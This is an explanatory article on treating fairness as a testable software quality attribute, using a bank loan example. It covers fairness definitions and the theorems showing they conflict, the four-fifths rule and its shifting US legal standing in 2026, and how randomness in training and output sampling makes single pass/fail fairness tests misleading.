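# Fairness as a software quality attribute and how to test for it in stochastic AI systems

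## What does it mean to treat fairness as a quality attribute of software?

Software is fair if its results do not improperly disadvantage people because of characteristics such as sex, race or age. Software engineering researchers mostly treat fairness as a quality attribute, a property that describes how well software behaves, like reliability or security. A team that treats fairness this way has to write down how much of it a system must have, test for it before release, and test again whenever the code or the data changes.

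### The basic terms

Software requirements cover both what a system must do and how well it must do it. A bank's loan system, for example, must accept applications, approve or refuse each loan, and store a record. These are functional requirements. The system might also have to answer within two seconds or keep running when a server fails. These are non-functional requirements, and each one demands that the system have some quality attribute to a given degree. A rule that approval rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points has the same form, with fairness as the attribute.

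However, fairness is less settled than other quality attributes such as reliability. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2022) briefly defines each attribute that practitioners had named as important in an earlier interview study. It defines reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a set number of uses or length of time, which already includes a way to measure it. It defines fairness as the ability to "operate in a fair and unbiased manner", which is circular, so anyone who wants to test for fairness must first specify what counts as fair.

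Machine learning adds a further difficulty. In an older loan system, a programmer wrote the decision rule by hand, for example to refuse anyone whose debts exceed a fixed share of income. A machine-learning component derives its rule from data, in this case the bank's past loans. This process is called training, and it produces a model. Many such components are stochastic, which means that training twice on the same data, or running twice on the same input, can give different results. The model is also only a small part of the system. Habibullah and colleagues point out that a non-functional requirement may apply to the training data, the learning algorithm, the trained model, the model's results, or the larger system that acts on those results. The requirement "The loan system must be fair" does not specify which of these the bank means.

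A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which treatment should not improperly depend. A test oracle is the rule or source that decides whether an observed result is acceptable. For a monthly loan repayment, the tester can calculate the correct figure and compare it with the software's output. For a refused loan there is usually no such figure, and the refusal alone does not show whether the applicant's race played a part. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), this is a central difference from ordinary testing. An ordinary oracle can typically judge the output for a single input, while a fairness oracle has to consider inputs and outputs from different demographic groups together.

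### How the idea developed

Chen and colleagues trace concern about fairness from the late 1960s, when psychometricians began to ask whether educational tests were fair, to studies of technology's social impact in the 1980s. It reached machine learning and software engineering around 2008.

In software engineering, *"Fairness Analysis" in Requirements Assignments* (Finkelstein, Harman and colleagues, 2008) dealt with fairness between customers rather than biased decisions. It looked at companies that build one product for several customers and cannot include every feature that each customer wants. One of its data sets came from Motorola and covered 35 candidate requirements for handheld communication devices, the estimated cost of each, and the differing priorities of four mobile telephone operators. The aim was to choose requirements for the next release so that no operator could complain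 of neglect.

Finkelstein and colleagues found no single accepted notion of fairness. A release might satisfy the same number of requirements for each customer, deliver the same value as each customer perceives it, or spend the same amount on each. So they turned each notion into a pair or group of measurable objectives. For the first, let N<sub>j</sub> be the number of customer j's requirements that the release fulfils. The objectives are to maximise the mean of N<sub>j</sub> over all customers and to minimise its standard deviation, which measures how unevenly fulfilled requirements are spread across customers. They kept the objectives separate rather than adding them into one score, and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate solutions, to look for releases in which no objective could improve without another getting worse. Among the best solutions, on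 both the Motorola data and a randomly generated data set, the unevenness between customers rose with the average number of fulfilled requirements. Because the search was stochastic, they ran it 20 times on each data set.

The people in this study are buyers negotiating over features, so a release could treat four operators fairly and still contain a function that discriminates against the public. But the paper established the habits of measuring fairness and expecting several reasonable measures of it to conflict, and the later field kept both.

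Discriminatory behaviour itself became a software engineering subject about ten years later. Brun and Meliou (2018) described their paper *Software Fairness* as a call to action. They had noticed that a new conference on fairness and accountability drew many experts in machine learning, policy and law, but few software engineers. Yet the faults they listed were in software products. An online translator swapped the pronouns in "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." when the text was translated into Turkish and back. Automatic video captions were more accurate for men's voices than for women's.

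Brun and Meliou's central claim is that biased training data is only one of many causes of bias in software. Bias can also come from vague requirements, poor design, coding mistakes and unexpected interactions between components, and better learning algorithms will not remove those causes. They therefore wanted fairness to be a "first-class entity" throughout development, as security had become. Engineers would elicit and specify fairness requirements, design for them, test and verify the result, and maintain fairness as the system evolved. Maintenance includes watching for discrimination regressions, which are changes to code or data that introduce discrimination into a system that lacked it, just as ordinary regression testing looks for changes that break something that used to work.

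Brun and Meliou use a loan example to show how easily a plausible fairness requirement can go wrong. If a bank requires equal approval rates for two races, a system could approve every tall applicant and no short applicant of one race, and do the reverse for the other. The rates may well be equal, so the system would meet the requirement while discriminating by race and height. If the bank instead requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in race, a system that lends only above a certain income would comply, but its approval rates would differ by race if income correlates with race. Brun and Meliou also cite a case in which developers constrained a decision-tree learner not to discriminate by gender on one data set, and its discrimination by race increased significantly. These examples support their point that fairness needs careful requirements work. However, they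 argue by analogy with security and do not measure whether treating fairness as a quality attribute yields fairer products.

The field grew quickly after that. FairWare, an international workshop on the subject, was held the same year (2018). Chen and colleagues, whose survey appeared in its final form in 2024, collected 100 papers on fairness testing alone and found that 89% dated from 2019 or later. In March 2023 they ran 48 keyword searches on DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and judged 67 of the 7,674 results relevant. They found another 25 papers by following references forwards and backwards, and 8 more through suggestions from researchers they contacted. They excluded fairness in networks and hardware. They also excluded diversity within development teams, because they were studying the fairness of the product rather than the process that makes it.

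*Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) had a wider scope, covering methods for reducing bias as well as finding it, and included 164 papers. Most of that work tests for unfair behaviour or tries to reduce it. Requirements and verification had received little study, and Soremekun and colleagues found few or no papers on when a set of fairness tests is sufficient. This is an uneven response to the 2018 appeal, which began with requirements. Fairness requirements have since received more attention, and by December 2025 they had their own review of practitioner sources, *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025).

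### Fairness bugs and fairness tests

Chen and colleagues based their definitions of fairness bugs and fairness testing on the standard ones for software. An ordinary bug is an imperfection in a program that makes its actual condition differ from the required one. A fairness bug is any imperfection in a software system that makes its existing fairness conditions differ from the required ones. Fairness testing is any activity designed to reveal fairness bugs by executing code. The tester runs a system S on a set of inputs I and checks whether the observed fairness condition C′ differs from the required condition C.

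For the loan system, the discrepancy might be that two applicants, identical except for sex, receive different answers, or that the gap in approval rates between groups exceeds the tolerance, the largest difference the requirement accepts. The tester needs more than one input to detect either discrepancy, a pair of applicants for the first and a set of applicants from different groups for the second.

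The phrase about executing code excludes two other ways of finding the same bugs, manual inspection and formal verification. A reviewer who reads the loan program and notices that it deducts points for certain neighbourhoods may well have found a fairness bug, but has not done fairness testing. In formal verification, an engineer proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input the proof's assumptions allow, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody ran. The exclusions are a sensible way to define a body of research, but a team that wants a fair product has no reason to limit itself to testing. A code review may find in minutes what a badly chosen set of test applicants would miss.

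Under this definition, a fairness bug can be in many parts of a system. Chen and colleagues count among the things to test the training data, the training program, the libraries it uses, the model, and the ordinary software around the model. Research has been much narrower, and most techniques examine the model's inputs and outputs. In their survey, they found no work that tested machine-learning libraries or the surrounding software for fairness bugs, although a user interface or data store that leaves out some groups can make the whole system unfair.

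The word "required" creates a more serious limitation, because whether a behaviour is a fairness bug depends on the fairness definition the developers adopted. If the bank never adopted one, its loan system cannot count as having a fairness bug, however badly it treats some applicants. Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* that unfair decisions often occur because nobody specified a fairness requirement explicitly, though people usually blame flawed algorithms or biased data. They add that such requirements are hard to elicit.

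### Where the international quality models put fairness

Teams that want a checklist of quality attributes often use standards published jointly by two international bodies, ISO and IEC. Their family of software quality standards, SQuaRE, distinguishes product quality, which concerns the software itself, from quality in use, which concerns what happens when people use it in a particular setting. The current version of the general product quality model, ISO/IEC 25010, does not include fairness among its nine characteristics, which are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

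ISO/IEC 25059 extends this model to AI systems. In the first edition, ISO/IEC (2023) added five sub-characteristics to product quality: user controllability, functional adaptability, robustness, transparency and intervenability, which is an operator's ability to step in and prevent harm. It also amended the description of functional correctness because machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances. Fairness is not one of the additions, but it appears in the other part of the model, quality in use, in a note to the definition of a sub-characteristic called "societal and ethical risk mitigation". The note lists fairness with accountability, privacy, human control of technology, labour practices and several other concerns, but gives no measure or threshold. CEN, the European standards committee, adopted this text without modification as EN ISO/IEC 25059 (2024).

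The draft second edition keeps fairness in the same note. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* reproduces the draft text, on which national bodies voted between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. The draft mainly aligns the standard with newer versions of the general models, adds a quality model for AI services, and makes environmental sustainability a sub-characteristic of performance efficiency. Its product table includes "inclusivity", but under interaction capability, which concerns whether the intended users can operate a product. In the bank, the user is often a loan officer, and the applicant, who bears the consequences of the decision, may never use the system.

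The new edition has not yet replaced the old one. ISO lists it as under development with voting closed, while arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page in a reference collection on software quality, already refers to a final draft. The catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of July 2027.

This placement matters because ISO/IEC offers the list of characteristics as a way for teams to check that their stated requirements are complete. A team that checks the loan system's requirements against the product characteristics will find an entry for response time but none for whether the system treats women and men alike. A separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in classification and regression, two common machine-learning tasks, across a system's life cycle. But it is outside the quality model, so a team has to learn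 of it separately.

### Quality, correctness or a matter of use

Where fairness belongs among software quality attributes depends on what kind of property it is, which is disputed. The answer also affects who should test for fairness and when.

Most software engineering researchers regard fairness as a non-functional property. On this view, the people who write the requirements must decide at the start of the project which groups to compare, how to measure fairness, and how large a difference between groups to tolerate. Testers check the system against these requirements before release and again after every retraining or code change. The main attraction of this approach is that someone is responsible for fairness at each stage. But engineers routinely trade quality attributes against each other, for example by giving up some ease of use for better security. Treating fairness as one of these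 attributes suggests that a bank may give up some of it for speed or profit, and engineers cannot decide on their own whether that is acceptable.

Other researchers treat fairness as part of correctness, so a loan system that discriminates is wrong, as it would be if it miscalculated interest. Albarghouthi, in *Fairness*, approaches decision-making programs through formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a program does. Developers and verification specialists then check fairness before release, and a failed proof blocks the release as any other wrong result would. Brun and Meliou favour verification where it is possible, but they describe why it is difficult. A single run can violate an ordinary correctness property, whereas many fairness properties are aggregates over many runs. Fairness properties are also often probabilistic, which limits the verification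 methods that apply. They often depend on who applies as well as on the program, so a proof about one population may not hold for another.

Relying on correctness causes another problem if correctness means agreement with past data. Chen and colleagues describe label bias, in which factors that should be irrelevant influenced the outcomes recorded in the training data. If the bank's officers used to refuse good applicants from one group, a model that reproduces their decisions exactly will score perfectly for accuracy and continue the discrimination. The correctness view therefore needs a separate fairness specification, which the non-functional view also requires. The two views also differ less now that ISO/IEC accept that machine-learning systems are correct only to a degree.

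The third position is that fairness belongs to a system's use in a social setting, which is roughly where ISO/IEC have put it. Brun and Meliou's example of E-Verify illustrates this, although they use it to show how bad data causes bias. E-Verify is a United States government system that employers can use to check whether new employees may work. One of the government databases behind it had more errors than another, and people whose records were in the worse database were rejected more often. Rejection rates were 30 times higher for naturalised citizens than for natural-born citizens, and 50 times higher for legal nonimmigrants. A tester who examined only the matching program, with clean records, could have found nothing wrong. A paper on self-driving cars in the proceedings of SIGSOFT's *FairWare '18* workshop (2018) similarly argues that different components can contribute to unfair behaviour,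 and that ethical analysis must happen at several levels and stages of development.

If fairness depends on how a system is used, the organisation that deploys it has to do much of the testing, with help from people who know the setting, and testing has to continue after release. Chen and colleagues include post-release testing in the testing process as runtime monitoring on new real-world inputs. However, a bank that waits for evidence from use discovers discrimination only after it has already refused applicants.

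Which view fits best depends largely on the requirement. If the bank requires that changing only an applicant's sex never change the decision, one pair of applicants is enough to show a violation, and the developer can look for such pairs before release without knowing who will apply. If the bank requires similar approval rates, the result depends on the applicants, so the same model could meet the requirement in one city and fail it in another. The developer can estimate the gap from sample data before release, but only the bank can measure it on its actual applicants.

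## How is a fairness requirement written so that it can be tested?

To test whether its loan system is fair, a bank needs a definition of fairness that a tester can measure. Common definitions fall into two families. Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires similar individuals to receive similar treatment. The bank's fairness requirement must also state which people and groups it covers, how large a difference is acceptable, and how sure the tester must be of the result.

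### Definitions that compare groups

The formulas here follow Chen and colleagues, with slightly simpler symbols. G is an applicant's group, such as women or men. Y is 1 if the applicant is creditworthy, meaning they would repay, and 0 if not. Ŷ is the system's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the probability of approval among members of group a.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in any two groups a and b:

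P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among creditworthy applicants only:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equalized odds requires this and also the same approval rate among applicants who are not creditworthy:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The approval rate among creditworthy applicants is the true positive rate, and the approval rate among the others is the false positive rate. Equal opportunity places no requirement on the false positive rate, so a bank could meet it while approving many people in one group who cannot repay, which may leave them in debt.

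### Definitions that compare individuals

For individual fairness, x is all the information the system receives about an applicant, such as income and employment history, except the sensitive attribute. The value of that attribute is g, and the system's output is M(x, g).

Fairness through awareness uses two measures of distance. One, d, gives the distance between two applicants i and j for the task at hand. The other, D, gives the distance between the probabilities of each outcome for them. The requirement is that outcomes never differ by more than the applicants do:

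D(M(x<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>i</sub>), M(x<sub>j</sub>, g<sub>j</sub>)) ≤ d((x<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>i</sub>), (x<sub>j</sub>, g<sub>j</sub>))

If D is the difference in approval probability and two applicants are 0.05 apart under d, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. Choosing d is difficult because someone has to decide how many years of employment make up for a given gap in income, and the test result depends on that decision.

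Causal fairness requires that changing only the sensitive attribute leave the output unchanged:

M(x, g) = M(x, g′), for every x and every pair of values g and g′

An input that breaks this rule is called a discriminatory instance. To check for one, a tester only has to be able to edit an input and run the system again, which doesn't require a theory of cause and effect in society.

Counterfactual fairness compares the applicant with the person he or she would have been as a member of another group. Other features may depend on the sensitive attribute, so they change too, from x to x′:

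P(M(x, g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(M(x′, g′) = y | X = x, G = g), for every outcome y and every other value g′

Suppose the bank lends only to people with at least five years of unbroken employment. A woman who took a career break to raise children has four years. To test causal fairness, the tester changes her sex to male and keeps the four years. The system refuses both versions of her application, so it passes. To test counterfactual fairness, the tester needs a causal model of how sex affects careers. If that model implies that as a man she would have taken no break and would now have seven years, the system approves the counterfactual applicant and fails the test.

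The two definitions agree when no other feature depends on the sensitive attribute, because then x′ equals x. When other features do depend on it, a system that never receives the applicant's sex still passes causal fairness, since changing a value the system does not read cannot change its output. Removing the attribute is called fairness through unawareness, and it leaves every correlated feature in place. Counterfactual fairness covers those features, but two analysts with different causal models may reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Chen and colleagues list the need for causal knowledge as the main disadvantage of counterfactual fairness, and ease of implementation as an advantage of causal fairness.

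### One loan model and several verdicts

Suppose the bank tests its system on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 600 applicants are creditworthy. The system approves 540 of them and 80 of the other 400. In group B, 400 are creditworthy, and the system approves 360 of them and 120 of the other 600.

| What the tester compares | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, all applicants (statistical parity) | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
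| Approval rate, creditworthy applicants (equal opportunity) | 90% | 90% | none |
| Approval rate, other applicants (with the row above, equalized odds) | 20% | 20% | none |
| Precision: creditworthy share of approved applicants | 87% | 75% | 12 points |

These 2,000 decisions pass a test for equalized odds but fail one for statistical parity by a wide margin, because group B is approved at 0.77 times the rate of group A. They also fail a test for equal precision, often called predictive parity, because a quarter of the loans to group B go to people who will not repay. Each definition of fairness is a different test oracle, and a tester cannot tell from the decisions alone which one is right.

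The oracles also need different information. For statistical parity, the tester needs only each applicant's group and the decision. For equalized odds, the tester must also know who was creditworthy, but a real bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can measure precision, which concerns only approved applicants, but it has to estimate the true and false positive rates. For causal fairness, the tester can invent applicants and needs no repayment records. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, and fairness through awareness needs an agreed distance. A bank should not write a requirement whose oracle needs information the bank cannot supply.

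### Why the system cannot satisfy every definition

Better engineering will not remove all of these disagreements. The system in the example approves 90% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others, so a group in which a share p is creditworthy has an approval rate of 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). This gives 62% for group A, where p is 0.6, and 48% for group B, where p is 0.4. When the shares differ, equalized odds and statistical parity can both hold only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which means that creditworthy applicants are no more likely to be approved than anyone else. Even a perfect system would fail statistical parity, because it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 14 for the imperfect system.

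In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result about precision and error rates, in work on tools that predict reoffending. In any group, wrong approvals divided by right approvals equal (1 − precision) / precision. Writing both kinds of approval in terms of p gives:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision but different values of p, the false positive rate and the true positive rate cannot both be the same in the two groups. This holds for yes-or-no decisions when precision is below 100% and the system approves at least some creditworthy people. If the bank raised precision in group B to group A's 87% and kept the true positive rate at 90%, the false positive rate in group B would have to fall to about 9%, compared with 20% in group A.

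Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 about three conditions for systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1. The first, calibration within groups, requires that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are creditworthy, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that creditworthy people have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who are not creditworthy. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of creditworthy people.

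Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to p, the share of creditworthy people in that group. If creditworthy people have the same average score v in both groups, and the rest have the same average score u, then pv + (1 − p)u = p in each group. When p differs between the groups, the only solution is v = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the shares nearly equal.

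These theorems rule out equality, or something close to it, on several measures at once. They don't show that fairness is impossible, although they are sometimes read that way. With a tolerance of 15 percentage points, the loan system would pass every check in the table, but that wouldn't settle whether a gap that large is acceptable.

They also leave open which definition to prefer, which depends largely on whether the bank trusts its record of who is creditworthy. Suppose that 100 of the 600 people in group B whom the bank recorded as bad risks would in fact have repaid, and that the system approved 20 of them, the same 20% as for the other 500. The true positive rate in group B is then 380 out of 500, or 76%, instead of 90%. The test for equalized odds would still pass, because it uses the faulty record. Statistical parity does not use that record, so it is worth checking as well when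 the labels are suspect.

### How to complete the requirement

A bank that chose equal opportunity might write its requirement like this:

> For completed personal loan applications from adults in the bank's home country, the approval rate among creditworthy applicants must not differ by more than five percentage points between women and men, between any two of three age bands, or between any two combinations of sex and age band. "Creditworthy" means able to repay on schedule for two years. A release passes only if the test data show with 95% confidence that these differences are within the limit. The system must also classify at least 84% of all applicants correctly and approve at least 85% of creditworthy applicants in every group.

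The result of a fairness test depends on which population the bank counts. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. An analyst could compare them with the population of Brooklyn, which they serve, or with that of New York City, from which the fire department recruits. Some US discrimination cases have failed because the comparison population was too broad. The bank must similarly choose whether to count everyone who starts an application or only those who complete one. If a confusing web form drives away older applicants, a test on completed applications will miss this loss.

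Brun and Meliou's example of tall and short applicants also applies to two sensitive attributes. If 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the system approves 70 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 70 white women, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, but the rate for Black women is 40 percentage points lower than for Black men. The requirement therefore has to name the combinations of attributes it covers. Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer people in each, so the requirement may also need to set a minimum group size.

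A fairness requirement should define which outcome counts as favourable. For a loan, "approved" may be too broad, because a loan at twice the usual interest rate is also an approval. Even when the decision is a plain yes or no, the choice of outcome matters if the bank compares groups by dividing their rates. Approval rates of 98% and 92% have a ratio of 0.94, which suggests little difference. But the corresponding refusal rates are 2% and 8%, so one group is four times as likely to be refused.

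**Measure and tolerance.** The measure specifies a statistic and whether to compare it between groups as a difference or a ratio. Approval rates of 5% and 3% differ by two points, but their ratio is 0.6. The difference shows how many people in every hundred the gap affects, while the ratio is more sensitive when approvals are rare. Someone with the authority to answer for the tolerance should set it, because no formula supplies it. It should reflect the harm a wrong refusal does and what the bank could achieve with another model.

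The requirement must state a **confidence level**, or how strong the evidence has to be, because a test on a sample only estimates the gap among all applicants. In the example, the bank must show that the gap is within the tolerance, not merely fail to find a larger one.

The requirement sets a minimum overall accuracy to exclude trivial solutions, such as approving everyone. A system that does this satisfies statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and both causal and counterfactual fairness, but it would be right for only half of the bank's 2,000 test applicants, against 85% for the existing system. The requirement also sets a minimum for each group, because developers could meet the overall minimum and still close a gap by treating the better-off group worse.

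### The four-fifths rule

Teams that do not want to choose a tolerance often borrow one from US employment law. Under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines (EEOC, 2024), the agencies that enforce the federal ban on job discrimination divide the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the highest rate of any group. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact. The loan system's ratio of 0.77 would fail a requirement that used this threshold.

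The regulation allows exceptions to the 80% threshold. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual. Even where there is adverse impact, an employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is valid for the job.

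Watkins and Chen traced the rule to 1972 guidance in California and found no official reason for the figure. According to an account from the drafters' meeting, some wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test as the first step, but the state's enforcement staff could not realistically run one. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, when the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to set priorities. The agencies wrote in their published answers to questions that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

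Computer scientists later turned the four-fifths rule into a fairness metric, which popular software toolkits now include. The metric leaves out the rule's exceptions and changes the comparison. In the definition that Watkins and Chen criticise, the tester divides the minority group's rate by the majority's, whereas the regulation uses whichever group has the highest rate. The metric would therefore miss a system that disadvantages the majority. Watkins and Chen also point out that the main US fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule, so a bank that adopts it is using a hiring rule that has no legal standing in lending. Even in employment cases, courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and one federal court held that meeting the rule was not a sufficient defence.

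The rule also works badly as a target. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, contrast its legal use, which is to assess whether a practice has already caused a disadvantage, with its use by developers as an objective when building a model. They warn that developers can game it. In the loan example, the bank could refuse another 20 creditworthy applicants from group A. That would lower the group's approval rate to 60% and raise the ratio to exactly 0.8, so the system would meet the rule without helping anyone in group B.

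### Its legal standing in 2026

The rule is part of disparate impact, a wider US doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971 under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The EEOC's guidance document *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

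The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. In its view, an unequal result should create liability only if it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not discuss the four-fifths figure itself.

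Other agencies have begun to act on the opinion. On 31 July OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In October, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

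Rescission would remove the rule from the EEOC's guidance but would not change the statute. As the National Law Review explains, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and some states and cities are adding requirements, such as bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the disparate-impact doctrine remains one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account when automated systems reject qualified people. The Justice Department's opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts, so employers cannot treat the matter as settled. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates employers' decisions about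 whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

Software teams should distinguish between measuring a gap and adjusting a system to close it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination, so measurement still has a legal use even under the Office's narrow reading. But the Office also considers a neutral-looking change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who retunes a hiring model until the ratio between racial groups reaches 0.8 could therefore create a legal risk while trying to remove one. A team that builds hiring software for the US should take legal advice before making such a change. It should also record any four-fifths check separately from its own fairness tolerance, and note the jurisdiction and date to which the check applies.

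## Why do ordinary pass/fail tests mislead on stochastic components?

A tester can check the loan system's monthly repayments with an ordinary unit test. An interest-free loan of €12,000 over 24 months should cost €500 a month. If the program returns any other figure, it has a bug. If it returns €500, it will return €500 for that loan every time, unless somebody changes the code. Both conclusions assume that the program is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

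A fairness test on a stochastic component may fail by chance, or pass once and fail when repeated. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if probability theory can also describe the differences. Randomly shuffling the training data is stochastic by this definition. But PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, also selects the fastest way to do its calculations while it runs, and this can change the result in ways that no probability model reliably describes. Most learned components have both kinds of variation, so testers cannot calculate all of it in advance and must measure some of it by repeating runs.

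A measured fairness gap can change for four reasons, and each needs a different kind of repetition:

| What varies | Example in the loan system | What the tester repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The bank retrains on the same past loans, but with other initial weights, another data order or other hardware | The training |
| Sample of test cases | The tester draws a different 1,000 applicants | The draw, with the model unchanged |
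| Output sampling | A language model picks its words partly at random, so one application can get two answers | The run, with the input unchanged |
| Change after release | Different people apply, or a supplier replaces the model | The whole test, at intervals |

Experiments can show separately how much a fairness score varies with the training data and with the test sample. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), for example, trained a new classifier on each of many samples of 1,000 records, then trained a single classifier and measured its fairness again on fresh samples of 1,000.

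### One pair of runs

Suppose the bank asks a language model to approve or refuse applications. For one application, the model approves with probability 0.7 whether the applicant is listed as a man or a woman, so it does not discriminate. The tester runs the application once as a man's and once as a woman's. The chance that the model approves the man and refuses the woman is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The two runs therefore disagree 42% of the time even though the model does not discriminate. A suite of 20 such pairs that required every pair to match would pass about once in 54,000 attempts.

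A matching pair proves just as little. If the model approved men with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5, half of all pairs would still match. The other half would disagree, which is not far above the 42% for the unbiased model. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. The biased model would favour the man in 35% of pairs and the woman in 15%, while the unbiased model would favour each in 21%. A tester needs many pairs to see that difference.

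For a component like this one, a causal fairness requirement has to apply to the probability of approval, not to each output, and a single output isn't enough to determine that probability.

Some recent audits measure a noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues measured this rate for a clinical AI agent. At default settings, 8.7% of pairs of repeated runs gave different answers, but the rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions to escalate to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If changing a patient's race altered 10% of this agent's decisions in each category, that rate would be well above the floor for intensive care but below the floor for controlled substances,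 where it would not be evidence of bias.

Even a rate above the noise floor may not be due to the sensitive attribute, because models also react to harmless changes of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical prompts and, as a control, paraphrased one sentence in each prompt instead. The paraphrases changed the answers about as often as the gender swaps did. Some effects exceeded this baseline, though, and large effects are often easy to tell from noise. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), repeating the unchanged prompts moved the models' choices on medical triage questions by an average of 1.1 percentage points, while the influences under study moved them by 15.0 points.

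### How much fairness varies between trainings

Much of the early evidence on training concerned small networks and image classifiers. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) tested 27 techniques for training image classifiers, 22 of them meant to reduce bias. They trained a classifier 16 times with each technique, using the same data, settings, software, hardware and seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so all 16 runs had the same initial weights and data order. The runs differed only in low-level details, such as how the software split calculations between processors and rounded the results.

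The paper's headline figure, "up to 12.6% fairness variance", is a range in percentage points, not a relative change or a statistical variance. With one technique, the demographic parity gap was 27.3% in the fairest of the 16 models and 39.9% in the least fair, the largest range among 189 combinations of technique and measure. The standard deviation in that case was 2.9 points, and for one baseline the gap varied by less than 0.1 point.

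Much smaller differences can reverse a verdict. On another measure, with a limit of 20%, one model passed at 17.9%, while another from an identical training run failed at 20.4%. Single runs can also make a technique that increases bias appear to reduce it. One run of a bias-reduction method scored 6.1% for bias, against 7.8% for a run of the baseline. Averaged over 16 runs, the method scored 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%, so on average the method made bias worse. Qian and colleagues also checked 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to 2020 and found that only 11 used several identical runs.

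A neural network starts from random weights, and the training program reshuffles the data before each pass through it, called an epoch. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested which of these two random choices causes more variation in measured fairness. They trained small networks to predict income from US survey data, with 50 runs in each of three settings: varying both the initial weights and the data order, varying only the weights, and varying only the data order. For each run, they averaged the gaps between women and men in true positive and false positive rates. Varying only the data order produced about as much spread in this average as varying both, and varying only the weights produced much less.

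They also tracked the fairness gap from epoch to epoch. In runs with the same data order and different initial weights, the gaps rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. In runs with the same weights and different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The last batches before training stops immediately affect the model, and small groups are the most exposed to this effect. High-income women were the smallest group in the data, and their predictions changed between epochs at almost twice the rate of any other group's. Overall performance varied far less, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the changes in fairness.

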